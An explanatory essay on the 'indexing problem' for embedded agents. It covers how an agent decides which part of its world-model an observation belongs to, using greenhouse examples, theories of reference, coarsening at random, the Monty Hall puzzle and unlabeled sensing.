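# The indexing problem for embedded agents: deciding which part of a world-model an observation belongs to

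## What the indexing problem is

The indexing problem is how to decide which part of a model of the world a piece of incoming information belongs to. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of abstraction and agency, named it in June 2020. In his first example, a client has a causal model of a system, with variables a, b and c, and hires an investigator to study that system. The investigator later reports "X=2", but the client's model has no variable called X. The investigator has evidently used different labels, so X might be a, b, c, or a quantity the model leaves out. The client cannot use the result without some idea of what X refers to.

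Wentworth doesn't say what the letters stand for. In a greenhouse, for example, a could be the outdoor temperature, b the heater setting on a dial from 0 to 5, and c the indoor temperature, with both temperatures in degrees Celsius. If X is a, it is a cold day and the plants may be fine. If X is b, the heater is running at a middling level. If X is c, the plants are close to freezing and need attention quickly. X could also be the number of cracked panes, for which the model has no variable. A client who assigns that number to a, b or c will form a false belief about the greenhouse from an accurate measurement.

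### The terms

A *causal model* is a set of variables, with rules for how each one depends on its direct causes. In the greenhouse, the heater setting depends on the outdoor temperature, because a thermostat turns the heater up on cold days, and the indoor temperature depends on both. People usually draw such a model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A *world-model* is an agent's internal description of the world. It is usually a very large causal model, in which the greenhouse would be a small part.

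A *latent variable* is a variable in the model that the agent does not observe directly. For example, soil temperature is latent for a grower who has no soil probe and must infer it from air temperature. A *datum* is one piece of incoming information, such as a thermometer reading, a line in a report, an image or a smell.

An *index* specifies which component of the world-model a datum came from. "Indoor air temperature" is an index, though usually an incomplete one, because any model that follows the greenhouse through time has separate variables for the indoor temperature at noon on Tuesday and at midnight on Friday. Attaching a reading to the wrong time can mislead as badly as attaching it to the wrong quantity. The word comes from programming, where indexing into a list means giving the position of the entry one wants. An agent that is unsure of the index has *index uncertainty*. Wentworth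 calls this "indexical uncertainty", a term other writers often reserve for uncertainty about which person, place or moment is one's own.

By his definition, an agent faces an indexing problem whenever it wonders where something came from. Here "where" means the components of the world-model to which the agent should attach the data. The answer may be a place on a map, a column in a table, or a step in a process.

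The client and the investigator are two people with two sets of labels, which could suggest that the trouble is one of communication. Wentworth's other cases have only one person in them:

- The last survivor of an apocalypse finds a photograph and wonders where somebody took it.
- A lost traveller comes out in front of a distinctive building and asks what place this is.
- A premodern natural philosopher looks through a telescope and wonders where the image really comes from, and whether to trust it.
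- Somebody smells oranges but sees no fruit.
- Somebody hears water but sees only desert.

### Shared names, and how they fail

People seldom notice the problem in everyday work because they agree on names. An engineer's model has a variable called "counterweight mass", and a shop's has one called "customer age". The data arrive with an object name and a field name, which the reader uses to find where each value belongs in the model. Databases depend on this matching, and it usually works.

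A name works only as long as both sides mean the same thing by it. Wentworth's example of a failure is a poorly documented API (an interface through which one program requests data from another) with a field named "date". The reader takes this for the date a document was signed, but it is the date the document was delivered. Both dates are variables in the reader's model, and the reader has picked the wrong one. The mistake is hard to catch because any single delivery date would also be plausible as a signing date. The reader discovers it later, if at all, when a contract appears to have been signed after the work done under it.

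His other example is a social scientist's data on "empathy" or "status", where each score is a weighted sum of answers to a questionnaire. That sum may not correspond to what other people mean by empathy or to how they measure it. In a causal model, empathy as the reader conceives of it is a latent variable. The score is a separate variable, which presumably depends on empathy but also on the wording of the questions, the weights the scientist chose and the way people like to present themselves. A reader who treats the score as a direct observation of empathy ignores these other influences. This does little harm if the questionnaire is good, but if it is bad, the reader has learned how people answer questionnaires and mistaken it for information about their character. The reader of the "date" field could fix the mistake by choosing a different variable from the same model, but here the reader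 may first have to add the right variable to the model.

Wentworth's remedy for both is to model the *data-generation process*, the chain of causes that turned a state of the world into the datum received, which he says takes a lot of work. For the API, the reader opens the code behind it and finds that the program fills in the field when a courier confirms delivery. For the questionnaire, the reader goes through the questions and the scoring procedure item by item. The reader can then see what each number depends on, and so what it is evidence about, without relying on its name.

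This remedy takes a lot of work, because somebody has to obtain and understand the code or procedure for every new source. Nobody does this for every field of every table. The remedy may also depend on names slightly more than it first appears to. The reader receives the code as a file with a title, and trusts that this file is the program that produced the data. This is a smaller assumption than trusting the word "date", but of the same kind.

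However, the method does not need names. It applies as readily to a telescope, where the process is the passage of light through lenses, as to a database. It also helps the client with X=2, who can use some knowledge of what the investigator was likely to measure, and how, to calculate what X=2 might refer to.

### Why an embedded agent's model is smaller than its world

None of the cases so far depends on the size of the agent, but Wentworth is interested in *embedded agents*, which are physical parts of the world they model and act on. A human is one, and so would be a robot that tends the greenhouse and warms the air with its motors as it works.

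*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how embedded agents are unusual by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the things around her.

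Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose that Emmy wanted to model her environment in every detail. She is part of that environment, so the model would have to include every detail of Emmy. That part alone would be as big as Emmy, and the model would still have to cover the rest of the world. More memory would not help, because the memory is also physical and the model would have to cover it too.

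*Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the same survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men worked, qualifies this. Depending on the definitions, an agent smaller than the world might still have the right world-model: it might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. A short set of equations can determine an enormous number of events, and such an agent would lack the capacity to write them out.

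With a small model, recording where data belong is trivial. The agent keeps a table with one row for each variable, and each row holds either a datum or a blank. The greenhouse model needs three rows. An embedded agent cannot draw up such a table because it cannot list all the variables in its world-model. Most of the places where a datum might belong are implied by the model but not written out in it. Wentworth expects a workable world-model to look like a program whose short pieces call one another repeatedly. The agent would then have to attach a datum to one particular call in a run it has never carried out.

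The limits on the model also make it harder to rule out that X is something else entirely. Statisticians and computer scientists often assume *realizability*, which means that the agent gives the true environment at least some probability before it begins to learn. An embedded agent cannot count on this, because the true environment may be too large for it to consider as a hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability an agent may estimate latent variables badly and fail to identify causal structure, even where it predicts tolerably well. So an agent may check a datum against every variable it can think of, find one that fits well, and still be wrong about the source.

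An agent in a world bigger than itself also needs *high-level* models, which describe tables and chairs but not atoms. MIRI points out that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict one another. A thermometer reading belongs to "air temperature" in the grower's model and to the motion of many molecules in a physicist's. An agent that uses both models needs an index into each and a way to translate between them.

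### Representing, inferring and updating

"Indexing" can refer to three separate tasks. An agent must be able to *represent* an index, with some notation or data structure that picks out a component of the model. It must *infer* which index is right for a given datum. It must then *update* the model so that the datum changes its other beliefs correctly.

In the greenhouse, representing an index means being able to write down both "indoor air, Tuesday, noon" and, when the grower knows no more than that, "indoor air, some time between Monday and Wednesday". Inferring an index means working it out from clues. If the investigator was carrying a thermometer and the heater's dial sits behind a locked panel, X is probably a temperature. Updating begins once the grower has concluded that the indoor air was at 2 degrees, and it means revising her beliefs about the soil, the plants and very possibly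 the heater.

The tasks depend on one another, since an agent cannot compare two candidate indices unless it can represent both. An embedded agent's bounded reasoning also makes inference harder. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, requires a definite probability for each possible observation under every hypothesis. MIRI notes that an agent that has not worked out the consequences of a belief does not know how much credit the belief deserves when an observation comes in. For example, whether "X is the indoor temperature" fits the number 2 better than its rivals depends on what the rest of the model implies about indoor temperatures, and in a large model the agent may have computed only a fraction of that. According to MIRI, embedded agents need a way of updating that works with limited resources and with uncertainty about what their own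 beliefs entail, which ordinary Bayesian updating does not provide.

Wentworth's 2020 proposals concern representation. He acknowledges that updating a compressed model on new data is a hard problem, and sets it aside. He offers the examples and advises modeling the data-generation process for inference, but gives no procedure for getting from that process to an answer. Even for representation, he says he has no complete solution, only an expectation of what one will look like.

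The circumstances partly explain this. Wentworth published the post on 22 June 2020. It is the second-to-last post in *Abstraction 2020*, his series toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency, which he wrote with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The project was wrapping up, and he meant the post as the first of several that would record where his thinking stood that week. He was also unsure whether the name was new, and asked readers to tell him if the problem already had a better one.

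## Why the problem remains when there are no other agents

Shared names require other people, so it would be natural to conclude that somebody with no one to talk to has no indexing problem. Wentworth claims the opposite, that an agent has to solve the problem even when nobody else exists. He supports the claim with his solitary examples, such as the found photograph, and does not spell out an argument. The examples suggest this one:

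1. A receiver can get an index from a shared name only because someone attached the datum to a thing first.
2. That first attachment cannot itself rest on a shared name.
3. Some data arrive with no sender.
4. So indexing comes before communication, and agents need it even where there is no communication.

The conclusion contains two claims. Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that indexing comes before communication. The claim that a solitary agent needs indexing depends only on premise 3, since the agent still has to decide where in its model to put data that no one sent. Someone with an unusual theory of names could therefore reject the first claim and still have to accept that the last person on Earth faces the indexing problem.

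### How a name becomes attached to a thing

In the greenhouse, a column headed "soil temperature" is useful to a reader in another city because somebody pushed a probe into the soil and typed that heading above its readings. The philosopher Saul Kripke's account of proper names has the same structure. *Kripke's theory of reference* quotes passages in which a name begins with a "baptism", where someone may point at the object, and then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who picked up the name "Richard Feynman" in a marketplace can refer to Feynman without being able to identify him, because a chain of speakers leads back to him.

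Kripke also allows people to fix a name by a description. A grower who finds the floor wet every morning may start talking about "the leak" before she has found one. This fits premise 1 even though nobody has had any contact with the leak yet, because the "thing" in premise 1 can be an unknown cause. She has already attached the wet floor to something in her model, namely whatever is causing it, and a colleague who hears about "the leak" relies on her having done so.

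The word "first" in premise 1 is harder to defend. Devitt explains in *Historical–causal theories* (1998) that people typically ground a name in its bearer through many perceptual encounters after the original naming. A theory of names needs this repeated grounding because the chains contain mistakes, and because a name can come to refer to something new even though nobody can change how it began. Suppose that a repairman moves the "north bed" sensor to the south bed, and the staff then water the south bed by it for ten years. At some point, "north bed temperature" on that display comes to mean the temperature of the south bed, whatever the installer intended. So premise 1 should say that people attached the name to a thing at some time, perhaps repeatedly, and not that one founding act settles what the name refers to. Indexing is therefore more common than the original premise suggests,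 because people do it again each time they check a name against the thing.

The receiver of a message must also work out the index from the words, however carefully the sender chose them. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and David Lorell describe Carol telling Alice a story in which a fox jumps. Something in Alice's brain has to turn Carol's words into a statement about a variable in Alice's own world-model, so that she can update on it. They call whatever does this a magic box, and treat how to model it as a central problem.

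### Why more names do not help

Premise 2 rules out an endless series of names. If somebody explains "soil temperature" as whatever probe 4 measures, the explanation helps only a reader who can already find probe 4. Anyone else needs an explanation of "probe 4", which may use a third name, and so on. The series ends only when somebody looks at a probe and sees where it is.

A sensor's name doesn't determine what it measures, even when the name is given before the first reading. A factory may print "ambient air" on a sensor's case, but the label will be true of the readings only if the installer hangs the sensor in open air. If he straps it to a heating pipe, it will measure the pipe. He can use the label to decide where to put the sensor, but he has to recognise the air for himself because the air isn't labelled.

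Children face the same difficulty with their first words, which nobody can explain to them in other words. A child may learn "dog" from a handful of dogs, far too few to rule out other meanings, such as "brown thing" or "front half of a dog", unless she already tends to treat dogs as a kind. Her model must contain something for the word to attach to.

Premise 2 allows names to be learned together. The way words occur together is also evidence about what they refer to. If "snark" means fur, and a speaker says "snark" nearly every time he says "gavagai", then "gavagai" is more likely to mean a rabbit than a cooked meal. However, a listener can only reason this way if she already has a model in which rabbits have fur and cooked meals do not. She may work out the references of many words together, but she still relies on knowledge that did not come from those words.

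### Data that nobody sent

In premise 3, a *sender* is someone who produces a sign for somebody else to interpret. An obvious objection is that somebody chose the photograph's view and pressed the shutter, other people designed the camera, and an architect designed the distinctive building. On this view, the survivor is still relying on other people, even though they are dead, and Wentworth's leading example does not involve a solitary agent.

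The objection is right that photographs come from people, and the survivor may well use what she knows about people, for example that they photograph lakes more often than car parks. But if the photographer wrote no caption, he has told her nothing about the place, and she is reasoning from what causes photographs. She would use the habits of deer in the same way to work out where a set of antlers came from, though she has no agreement with deer about what antlers mean.

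The indexing problem is easier to see when an observation has no sender to misidentify. Suppose a woman alone in a valley shouts and hears an echo two seconds later. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, and it has gone there and back, so the surface that reflected it is about 340 metres away. If there are cliffs at that distance on both sides of the valley, she has to decide which one the echo came from. She made the original sound, but the echo is not a message from anybody. If she finds what looks like a footprint in mud, she has to decide whether it came from a bear, some other animal, or a stone that has come loose. Even if a bear made it, the bear did not leave it for her to read. Similarly, what sounds like water could be a stream or wind in dry leaves.

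The philosopher John Perry gave an example in which the source of the observation is the agent himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts that he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every circuit until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. In his world-model, he had assigned the sugar to another shopper when it belonged to himself. None of the other people in the shop told him anything, and he could have made the same mistake in an empty shop if he had not known it was empty.

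### Two meanings of "no other agents"

So far "no other agents" has meant that there is nobody to agree on names with, which is what Wentworth means. Philosophers who write about indexical uncertainty often consider someone who may have duplicates and does not know which of them he is. They could take "no other agents" to mean that there are no duplicates, and might then wonder whether any index uncertainty is left.

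*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) distinguishes *superficially* self-locating uncertainty from *pure* self-locating uncertainty. An example of the first is Adlam waking without an alarm and not knowing what time it is. There is only one of her, and in any possible world (any complete way things could be) she wakes at exactly one time on a given morning, so the times she is considering belong to different possible worlds. Biological processes determine which of those worlds is the actual one. An example of the second is Dr Evil learning that someone has made a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences. Both men exist in the same possible world, and no physical process determines which of them "he" is. Adlam considers nearly all everyday uncertainty about one's location to be superficial.

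Wentworth's cases are all of the everyday kind. The photographer stood in one place, so "the northern lake" and "the southern lake" are answers that hold in different possible worlds. The smell of oranges has some definite source or sources in each world. Only the lost traveller asks about himself, and there is one traveller in front of one building. All these questions would remain open even if there were no other speakers and no duplicates. Their answers also depend on how the datum or the person got there, so facts about that process are evidence about the index.

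Even a complete description of the world may not solve the traveller's problem. Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library. According to Perry, however much Lingens reads, he will not know who or where he is until he can say "I am Lingens" and identify the aisle he is in. Philosophers dispute what kind of knowledge he lacks, but all that matters here is that he still has an index to find even though nobody resembles him.

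### Labelling one's own records

A solitary agent still faces the indexing problem, although labelling observations for her own later use might seem to avoid it. The survivor writes "creek, 4 March, 30 litres a minute" in her notebook. When she reads the entry in April, she knows at once which part of her world-model the number belongs to, because she wrote the label herself and is unlikely to have changed what she means by "creek".

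This works only because she stood by the creek with a bucket in March and decided that the flow she was measuring was the creek's. Her label records that decision, so the notebook is an instance of premise 1 in which the same person writes and uses the label.

Suppose rain then gets into the notebook and washes away all of an entry except "30". The survivor is now in the same position as the client who received "X=2", except that the missing investigator is herself and she cannot remember what she measured. The entry comes between two others from early March, and she was measuring water that week. The creek has never run below 20 litres a minute, and the spring behind the hut has never exceeded 5, so the 30 is probably from the creek. She has inferred the index without the label, using the value and what she knows about how she keeps her records.

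A wrong label is worse than a lost one. Suppose she wrote "heard the creek running, 9 June" after a windy night, but what she heard was the pines. She has no reason to doubt the entry, so in August she plans a journey on the assumption that the creek runs in June. When the label washed off, she knew she was uncertain, but here she is confidently wrong and will remain so until another observation conflicts with the entry. She might recall that the creek bed was dry the next morning and ask what else could have made the sound. She then has to index the original sensation again, and she can't rely on the label to do it because she now doubts the label.

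She could lower her risk of error by recording less, for example "a rushing sound, at night, 9 June". But that entry would be less useful, because it describes only what she heard and when. She would still have to work out whether the sound came from the creek or the pines, which may or may not take more than ordinary inference.

### Symbol grounding and the pointers problem

Indexing is easy to confuse with two other problems, partly because Wentworth's "X=2" raises all three. The client has to learn what the symbol X means, which of her own variables matches the investigator's, and where the number 2 belongs. Cases with only one agent help to separate these problems.

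*Symbol grounding* is the problem of how symbols inside a system come to mean anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates the question as how an artificial system's representations could be meaningful independently of the people who interpret them. The client is much better off than the dictionary learner, because she knows what her own variables mean.

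Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example that shows how the problems differ. An encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, would be useless until somebody found a short text in both Linear A and English. Armstrong writes *g*<sub>A</sub> for the map from features of the world to the writer's symbols, and *g*<sub>B</sub> for the map from the same features to the reader's. The bilingual text supplies *g*<sub>B</sub> ∘ *g*<sub>A</sub><sup>−1</sup>, which goes from the writer's symbol back to the feature and then to the reader's symbol. A reader who uses it to translate "the harvest failed that year" understands every word but may not know which year it was, so she has the meaning without the index. An archaeologist can be in the reverse position if she knows which storeroom a clay tablet came from and which scribe wrote it but cannot read it. Harnad similarly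 notes that an image in a camera has a causal connection to an object without meaning that object.

The problems overlap when someone asks how well a symbol tracks what it represents. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong discusses the old dispute over whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, and suggests that the real trouble is that its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature. For example, a lamp next to a thermostat can produce a high reading in a cold room. Armstrong and a grower with an indexing problem would both need to know what caused the reading. Armstrong would conclude from such failures that the reading is poorly grounded as a symbol for room temperature, while the grower would conclude that this particular reading belongs to the air beside the lamp.

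Armstrong later gave a stricter test for one agent's symbols in terms of another's. Agent B regards A's symbol as perfectly grounded if one of B's own features always matches it, meaning that whatever B has experienced, she gives any value the same probability for the symbol as for the feature. Armstrong considers this too demanding. If the symbol is A's count of the people in a room, B should trust it when A is in the room and she is not, but not when their positions are reversed. The test doesn't help the woman who hears an echo, because she has to choose a cliff even though there is no other agent's symbol for her to assess.

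In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the latent variables in an agent's model and asks what, if anything, they correspond to in the environment or in another world-model. He is mainly concerned with values. Much of what people care about, such as trees and other people's happiness, is latent in their models, so an AI system must know what those variables stand for in order to help them. One of his examples is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. It is unclear what a helper should do for her if there are no ghosts.

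The indexing problem arises only when an agent has data to place in its model, whereas the pointers problem can arise without any. Wentworth notes that people value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about. They may never receive any information about a particular stranger, so they have nothing to index, but their values still refer to that stranger.

The indexing problem overlaps with the pointers problem when someone asks whether an index is correct. Suppose a person who believes in ghosts hears footsteps in the attic and attributes them to the ghost. Her model has a variable for the ghost, and the sound may fit that variable better than any other. But the variable corresponds to nothing in the house, so no ghost made the sound. An observation can be correctly assigned to a variable only if the variable corresponds to something in the world, so every claim that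 an index is correct assumes an answer to the pointers problem for at least that variable.

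## Inferring an index from how the data were produced

Wentworth's advice leaves out the step from the data-generation process to an index. An agent that can list the candidate sources of a datum can take this step using probability theory. It adds a variable to its model whose value is the component that produced the datum, and infers that variable like any other latent variable.

### The association variable

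This added variable is called an *association variable* and written k. The name comes from radar tracking, where "data association" means deciding which echo belongs to which aircraft.

For the client who hears "X=2", k can be a, b or c. She needs two numbers for each candidate. P(k) is the probability she gives that source before she hears the report, perhaps based on which instruments the investigator owns. P(datum | k) is the probability of this report if k is the source. Their product is the probability that k is the source and the report is 2. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1:

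P(k | datum) = P(k) · P(datum | k) / Σ<sub>j</sub> P(j) · P(datum | j)

The sum is the same for every candidate, so people usually leave it out and write Bayes' rule for the unknown index k as P(k | datum) ∝ P(k) · P(datum | k), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the client has no idea which variable the investigator studied, so she gives each of the three candidates a prior probability of one third. Her uncertainty about each variable follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the mean and standard deviation in the table below. To simplify the arithmetic, she treats the variables as independent, although in a real greenhouse the heater setting depends on the weather. Because the variables are continuous, P(datum | k) is a density, the height of candidate k's bell curve at the reported number.

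| Candidate for X | Mean | Standard deviation | Density at 2 | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, outdoor temperature | 0 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| b, heater setting | 2 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.75 |
| c, indoor temperature | 5 | 3 | 0.081 | 0.15 |

The densities add up to 0.534, and 0.399 is 75% of that. The indoor temperature gets only 15%, even though 2 is a fairly ordinary value for it, because its curve is wide and therefore low everywhere. If the investigator rounds to whole numbers, the probabilities hardly change, becoming 12%, 73% and 15%.

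These figures assume that X is one of the three. The client could add a fourth value of k for a source her model leaves out, such as the number of cracked panes, if she has some idea of what numbers it would produce.

### What the client should now believe

There is a 10% chance that the outdoor temperature, a, is exactly 2, and a 90% chance that the report was unrelated to it. Her new belief about a is a mixture of these two possibilities, and her beliefs about b and c are mixtures of the same kind. The mean of a rises from 0 to 0.2 and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.12, so she is now slightly less certain about the outdoor temperature. The mean of b stays at 2 while its standard deviation halves. The mean of c falls from 5 to about 4.5.

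The variables also stop being independent. Suppose the client checks the heater and finds the dial at 1.4. X was therefore not the heater setting, which leaves a 40% probability that it was the outdoor temperature and 60% that it was the indoor temperature. Reading the dial alone lowers her estimate of the indoor temperature to 3.2 degrees.

Keeping all three candidates takes more work than assigning the report outright to b, the most probable source, but it can lead her to a different decision. Outright assignment would set b to 2 and leave a and c unchanged. Suppose she loses her plants if the indoor air is at 2 degrees or colder. Before the report, the probability that it was this cold was 16%. It rises to 29% if she keeps all three candidates and stays at 16% if she assigns the report to b. If driving over to check is a fifth as bad as losing the plants, she should go, but assigning the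 report to b would lead her to stay at home. It would also leave her with no record that the 2 might belong elsewhere, so when she sees the dial at 1.4, she may conclude that the dial is broken.

Statisticians who work with imperfectly matched records have the same reason not to commit to a single matching. *Finite-Sample Inference for Sparsely Permuted Linear Regression* (2026) gives a way to draw valid conclusions about regression coefficients while the alignment of the records is uncertain.

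Keeping every candidate takes more and more memory, though. Twenty reports with three candidates each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, so an agent with limited memory eventually has to drop the improbable ones, and it will occasionally drop the right one.

Data can also help index one another. Suppose the investigator sends three numbers, 2, 0 and 6, and the client knows that each came from a different variable. The 6 almost certainly belongs to the indoor temperature, and the 0 fits the outdoor temperature much better than the heater, so the probability that the 2 is the heater setting rises from 75% to 98%.

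### Which link of a causal chain the datum came from

The candidates for X=2 exclude one another, because if X is the heater setting then it isn't the indoor temperature. But several explanations for how a photograph looks can be true at once. Suppose the survivor's photograph of a lake has a yellow cast. Light left the scene, passed through a lens and changed the film, somebody made a print, and the paper aged. If she asks where the yellow "came from", her question is ambiguous, because every step affected what she sees. The answer may be the evening sun, the film, the paper or several of these.

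The ambiguity goes away if she separates what she observes from what she infers. She observes the print's current colours, which are the end of the chain, so the datum belongs there. She infers the earlier links by reasoning backwards through a causal model of the chain. The association variable then indicates which whole chain produced the print, for example one that starts at the northern lake or one that starts at the southern lake.

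Suppose she thinks that 30% of photographs show evening light, that 20% of old prints have yellowed, that the two are independent, and that either is enough to produce the cast. A print then has a cast with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Given the cast, the probability of evening light rises from 30% to 0.30/0.44, or 68%, and the probability of yellowed paper rises from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or 45%. These add up to more than 100% because both can be true.

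Next she looks at the print's border, which was originally white and which the evening sun could not have coloured. If the border is yellow too, the paper has aged, and the probability of evening light goes back to 30%. If the border is still white, the cast must come from the light. She can therefore use the border to learn about the sky over the lake, even though the border doesn't show it. If she had attributed the yellow to the scene at the start, she would have believed the photo showed a sunset and had no reason to look at the border.

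The same reasoning applies to the greenhouse. Suppose X is the indoor temperature and the thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree, so its error has a variance of 1. The client's uncertainty about the air has a variance of 9, and the reading is 3 degrees below what she expected. She should therefore attribute nine tenths of the gap to the air and one tenth to the thermometer. Her best estimate is that the air is at 2.3 degrees and the thermometer is reading 0.3 degrees too low.

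A chain has no natural starting point. For example, the light on the lake came from the sun. How far back the agent should model the chain depends on what it wants to know. The survivor needs to trace it back to the lake, while someone restoring old prints could stop at the paper.

### When the agent can ignore the process

The calculation for X=2 assumed that the investigator chose what to report without regard to the values. Suppose he instead measured all three variables and reported the smallest number. For X to be the heater setting, both temperatures must be above 2, and the outdoor temperature is above 2 only about 2% of the time. When the client includes this in P(datum | k), the probabilities become 73% for the outdoor temperature, 24% for the heater and 3% for the indoor temperature. The most probable index changes even though the number and her beliefs about the greenhouse are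 the same as before.

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses the Monty Hall puzzle to examine when an agent can safely leave such things out. A contestant picks door 1 of three. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host knows where the car is and never opens the contestant's door or the car's. He opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he could open either door 2 or door 3.

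- If the car is behind door 1, which has probability 1/3, he opens door 3 with probability q.
- If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3.
- If it is behind door 3, he cannot open door 3.

The probability that the car is behind her door is therefore (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3), which simplifies to q/(1+q). If the host tosses a coin when he has a choice, q is 1/2 and the probability is 1/3, so she should switch. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, q is 0 and the car must be behind door 2.

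The datum shows that a goat is behind door 3, but it also came from the host's choice, which depended on where the car was. A contestant who attaches the datum only to door 3 will rule out that door and assign probability 1/2 to each of the others. Grünwald and Halpern call this conditioning in the *naive space*, which contains only the possible positions of the car. The *sophisticated space* also includes what the host would do in each case.

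The naive answer is right when q is 1. But a host with q = 1 opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees him open door 2 should give her own door no chance. As Grünwald and Halpern show for an equivalent puzzle about three prisoners, no protocol makes the naive answer right for both doors the host might open. Her door has a 1/3 chance before he opens anything, and its probabilities after each possible opening must average to 1/3, so they can't both be 1/2. *Safe Probability* (2016) attributes the error to the fact that the reports "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3" overlap, so they do not partition the possibilities.

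Heitjan and Rubin stated the general condition, *coarsening at random*, in 1991. A coarse report narrows down the possible states of the world without singling one out, as "door 1 or 2" does for the car. Coarsening at random holds if a report is equally probable in every state compatible with it, meaning that P(report U | w) is the same for every state w in U that has nonzero probability. Naive conditioning is correct exactly when this holds, a theorem that Grünwald and Halpern credit to a 1997 paper by Gill, van der Laan and Robins. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the report in that state, and the second factor cancels if it is the same for every compatible state. In the Monty Hall puzzle it doesn't cancel, because the report "door 1 or 2" has probability q if the car is behind door 1 and probability 1 if it is behind door 2.

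Suppose instead that the host has forgotten where the car is and tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3. He opens door 3 and finds a goat. The probability of this was 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so coarsening at random holds and the naive answer is correct. Grünwald and Halpern describe a general mechanism of this kind, in which something picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world, and the sensor reports which of its non-overlapping categories the world falls into. An investigator who decides whether to read the thermometer or the dial before looking at either fits this description, as long as he reports which one he read.

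Grünwald and Halpern mainly show that the condition rarely holds. It holds for every assignment of probabilities only if the possible reports never overlap. If there are just two possible reports and they overlap, it can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

An agent can't usually check whether coarsening at random holds by looking at past reports either. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any pattern of reports is consistent with it. The agent may still reject the condition, because for some sets of reports it can hold only if states that the agent considers possible have zero probability. But to accept the condition, the agent has to know something about the process that produced the reports, even if only that it is a kind of process the agent can ignore.

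How the data were produced matters even when data are missing. If a greenhouse sensor fails to report on one night in ten, whatever the weather, a missing reading is no evidence about the temperature. But suppose its battery is weak in the cold, so that it fails on half of all freezing nights and a tenth of the others. If a fifth of nights are freezing, a night with a missing reading has a 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or 56%, probability of having been freezing. A grower who ignores the missing readings will underestimate how often the greenhouse freezes.

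An agent can sometimes decide what to do without knowing exactly how its data were produced. The Monty Hall contestant doesn't need to know q, because her chance of winning if she stays, q/(1+q), is never more than 1/2, so switching never lowers her chances. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for situations like this, where naive conditioning is wrong and the agent doesn't know how the reports are selected.

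### Variables with identical roles

Even complete knowledge of the process that produced the data may not determine the index. Suppose a greenhouse has a north bed and a south bed, and the client's model gives them the same distribution of temperatures, the same relations to every other variable and the same prior probability of being the source. Any temperature report is then equally likely from either bed, so the client's probability for each bed stays at 50%. More reports will not help if the beds also play identical roles in producing them.

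Unnikrishnan, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli (2015), in *Unlabeled Sensing with Random Linear Measurements*, give an example in which a small difference in how readings are produced is enough to match them to their sources. In greenhouse terms, one probe measures the north bed, another the south bed, and a third sits in a duct that mixes air from the two, with 70% coming from the north bed. If the north bed is at 10 degrees and the south bed at 20, the duct is at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 degrees. The client receives the readings in an unknown order, as 20, 10 and 13. The duct's reading must be the middle number, 13, because a mixture's temperature lies between those of its ingredients. The north bed supplies more of the air, so its reading must be the one closer to 13, which is 10.

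Unnikrishnan and colleagues have to exclude an even mixture, because the duct would then be at 15 degrees, equally far from both beds, and swapping the beds would produce the same three numbers. The client would still know that one bed is at 10 degrees and the other at 20, so she would know that a bed needs heating, but not which valve to open.

### Many measurements in an unknown order

The main theorem of the same paper concerns *unlabeled sensing*. An agent wants to know n quantities, and each of its measurements is a weighted sum of them, as the duct's temperature was. The agent knows every set of weights, but not which set belongs to which measurement. One of the paper's examples is a blindfolded person who samples the height of an uneven floor without knowing where each sample comes from.

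With labels, n measurements are normally enough to find n unknowns. Unnikrishnan and colleagues proved that 2n are enough without labels, under these conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, and the agent knows them all.
- The measurements contain no noise.
- The results may be an unlabelled selection from a longer list of possible measurements, as long as there are at least 2n results.

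The unknowns are then uniquely determined with probability 1, and one draw of weights works for every possible set of unknowns. The random weights give each measurement a different role, so the symmetry between the two beds almost never occurs.

Their example with two unknowns, x and y, shows that three measurements can be too few. The measurements are x, y and x + 2y. If x is 1 and y is −3, the results are 1, −3 and −5. If x is −5 and y is 1, the results are −5, 1 and −3. These are the same three numbers, so an agent that has lost the order cannot tell which pair is right. A fourth measurement, x − y, gives 4 for the first pair and −6 for the second.

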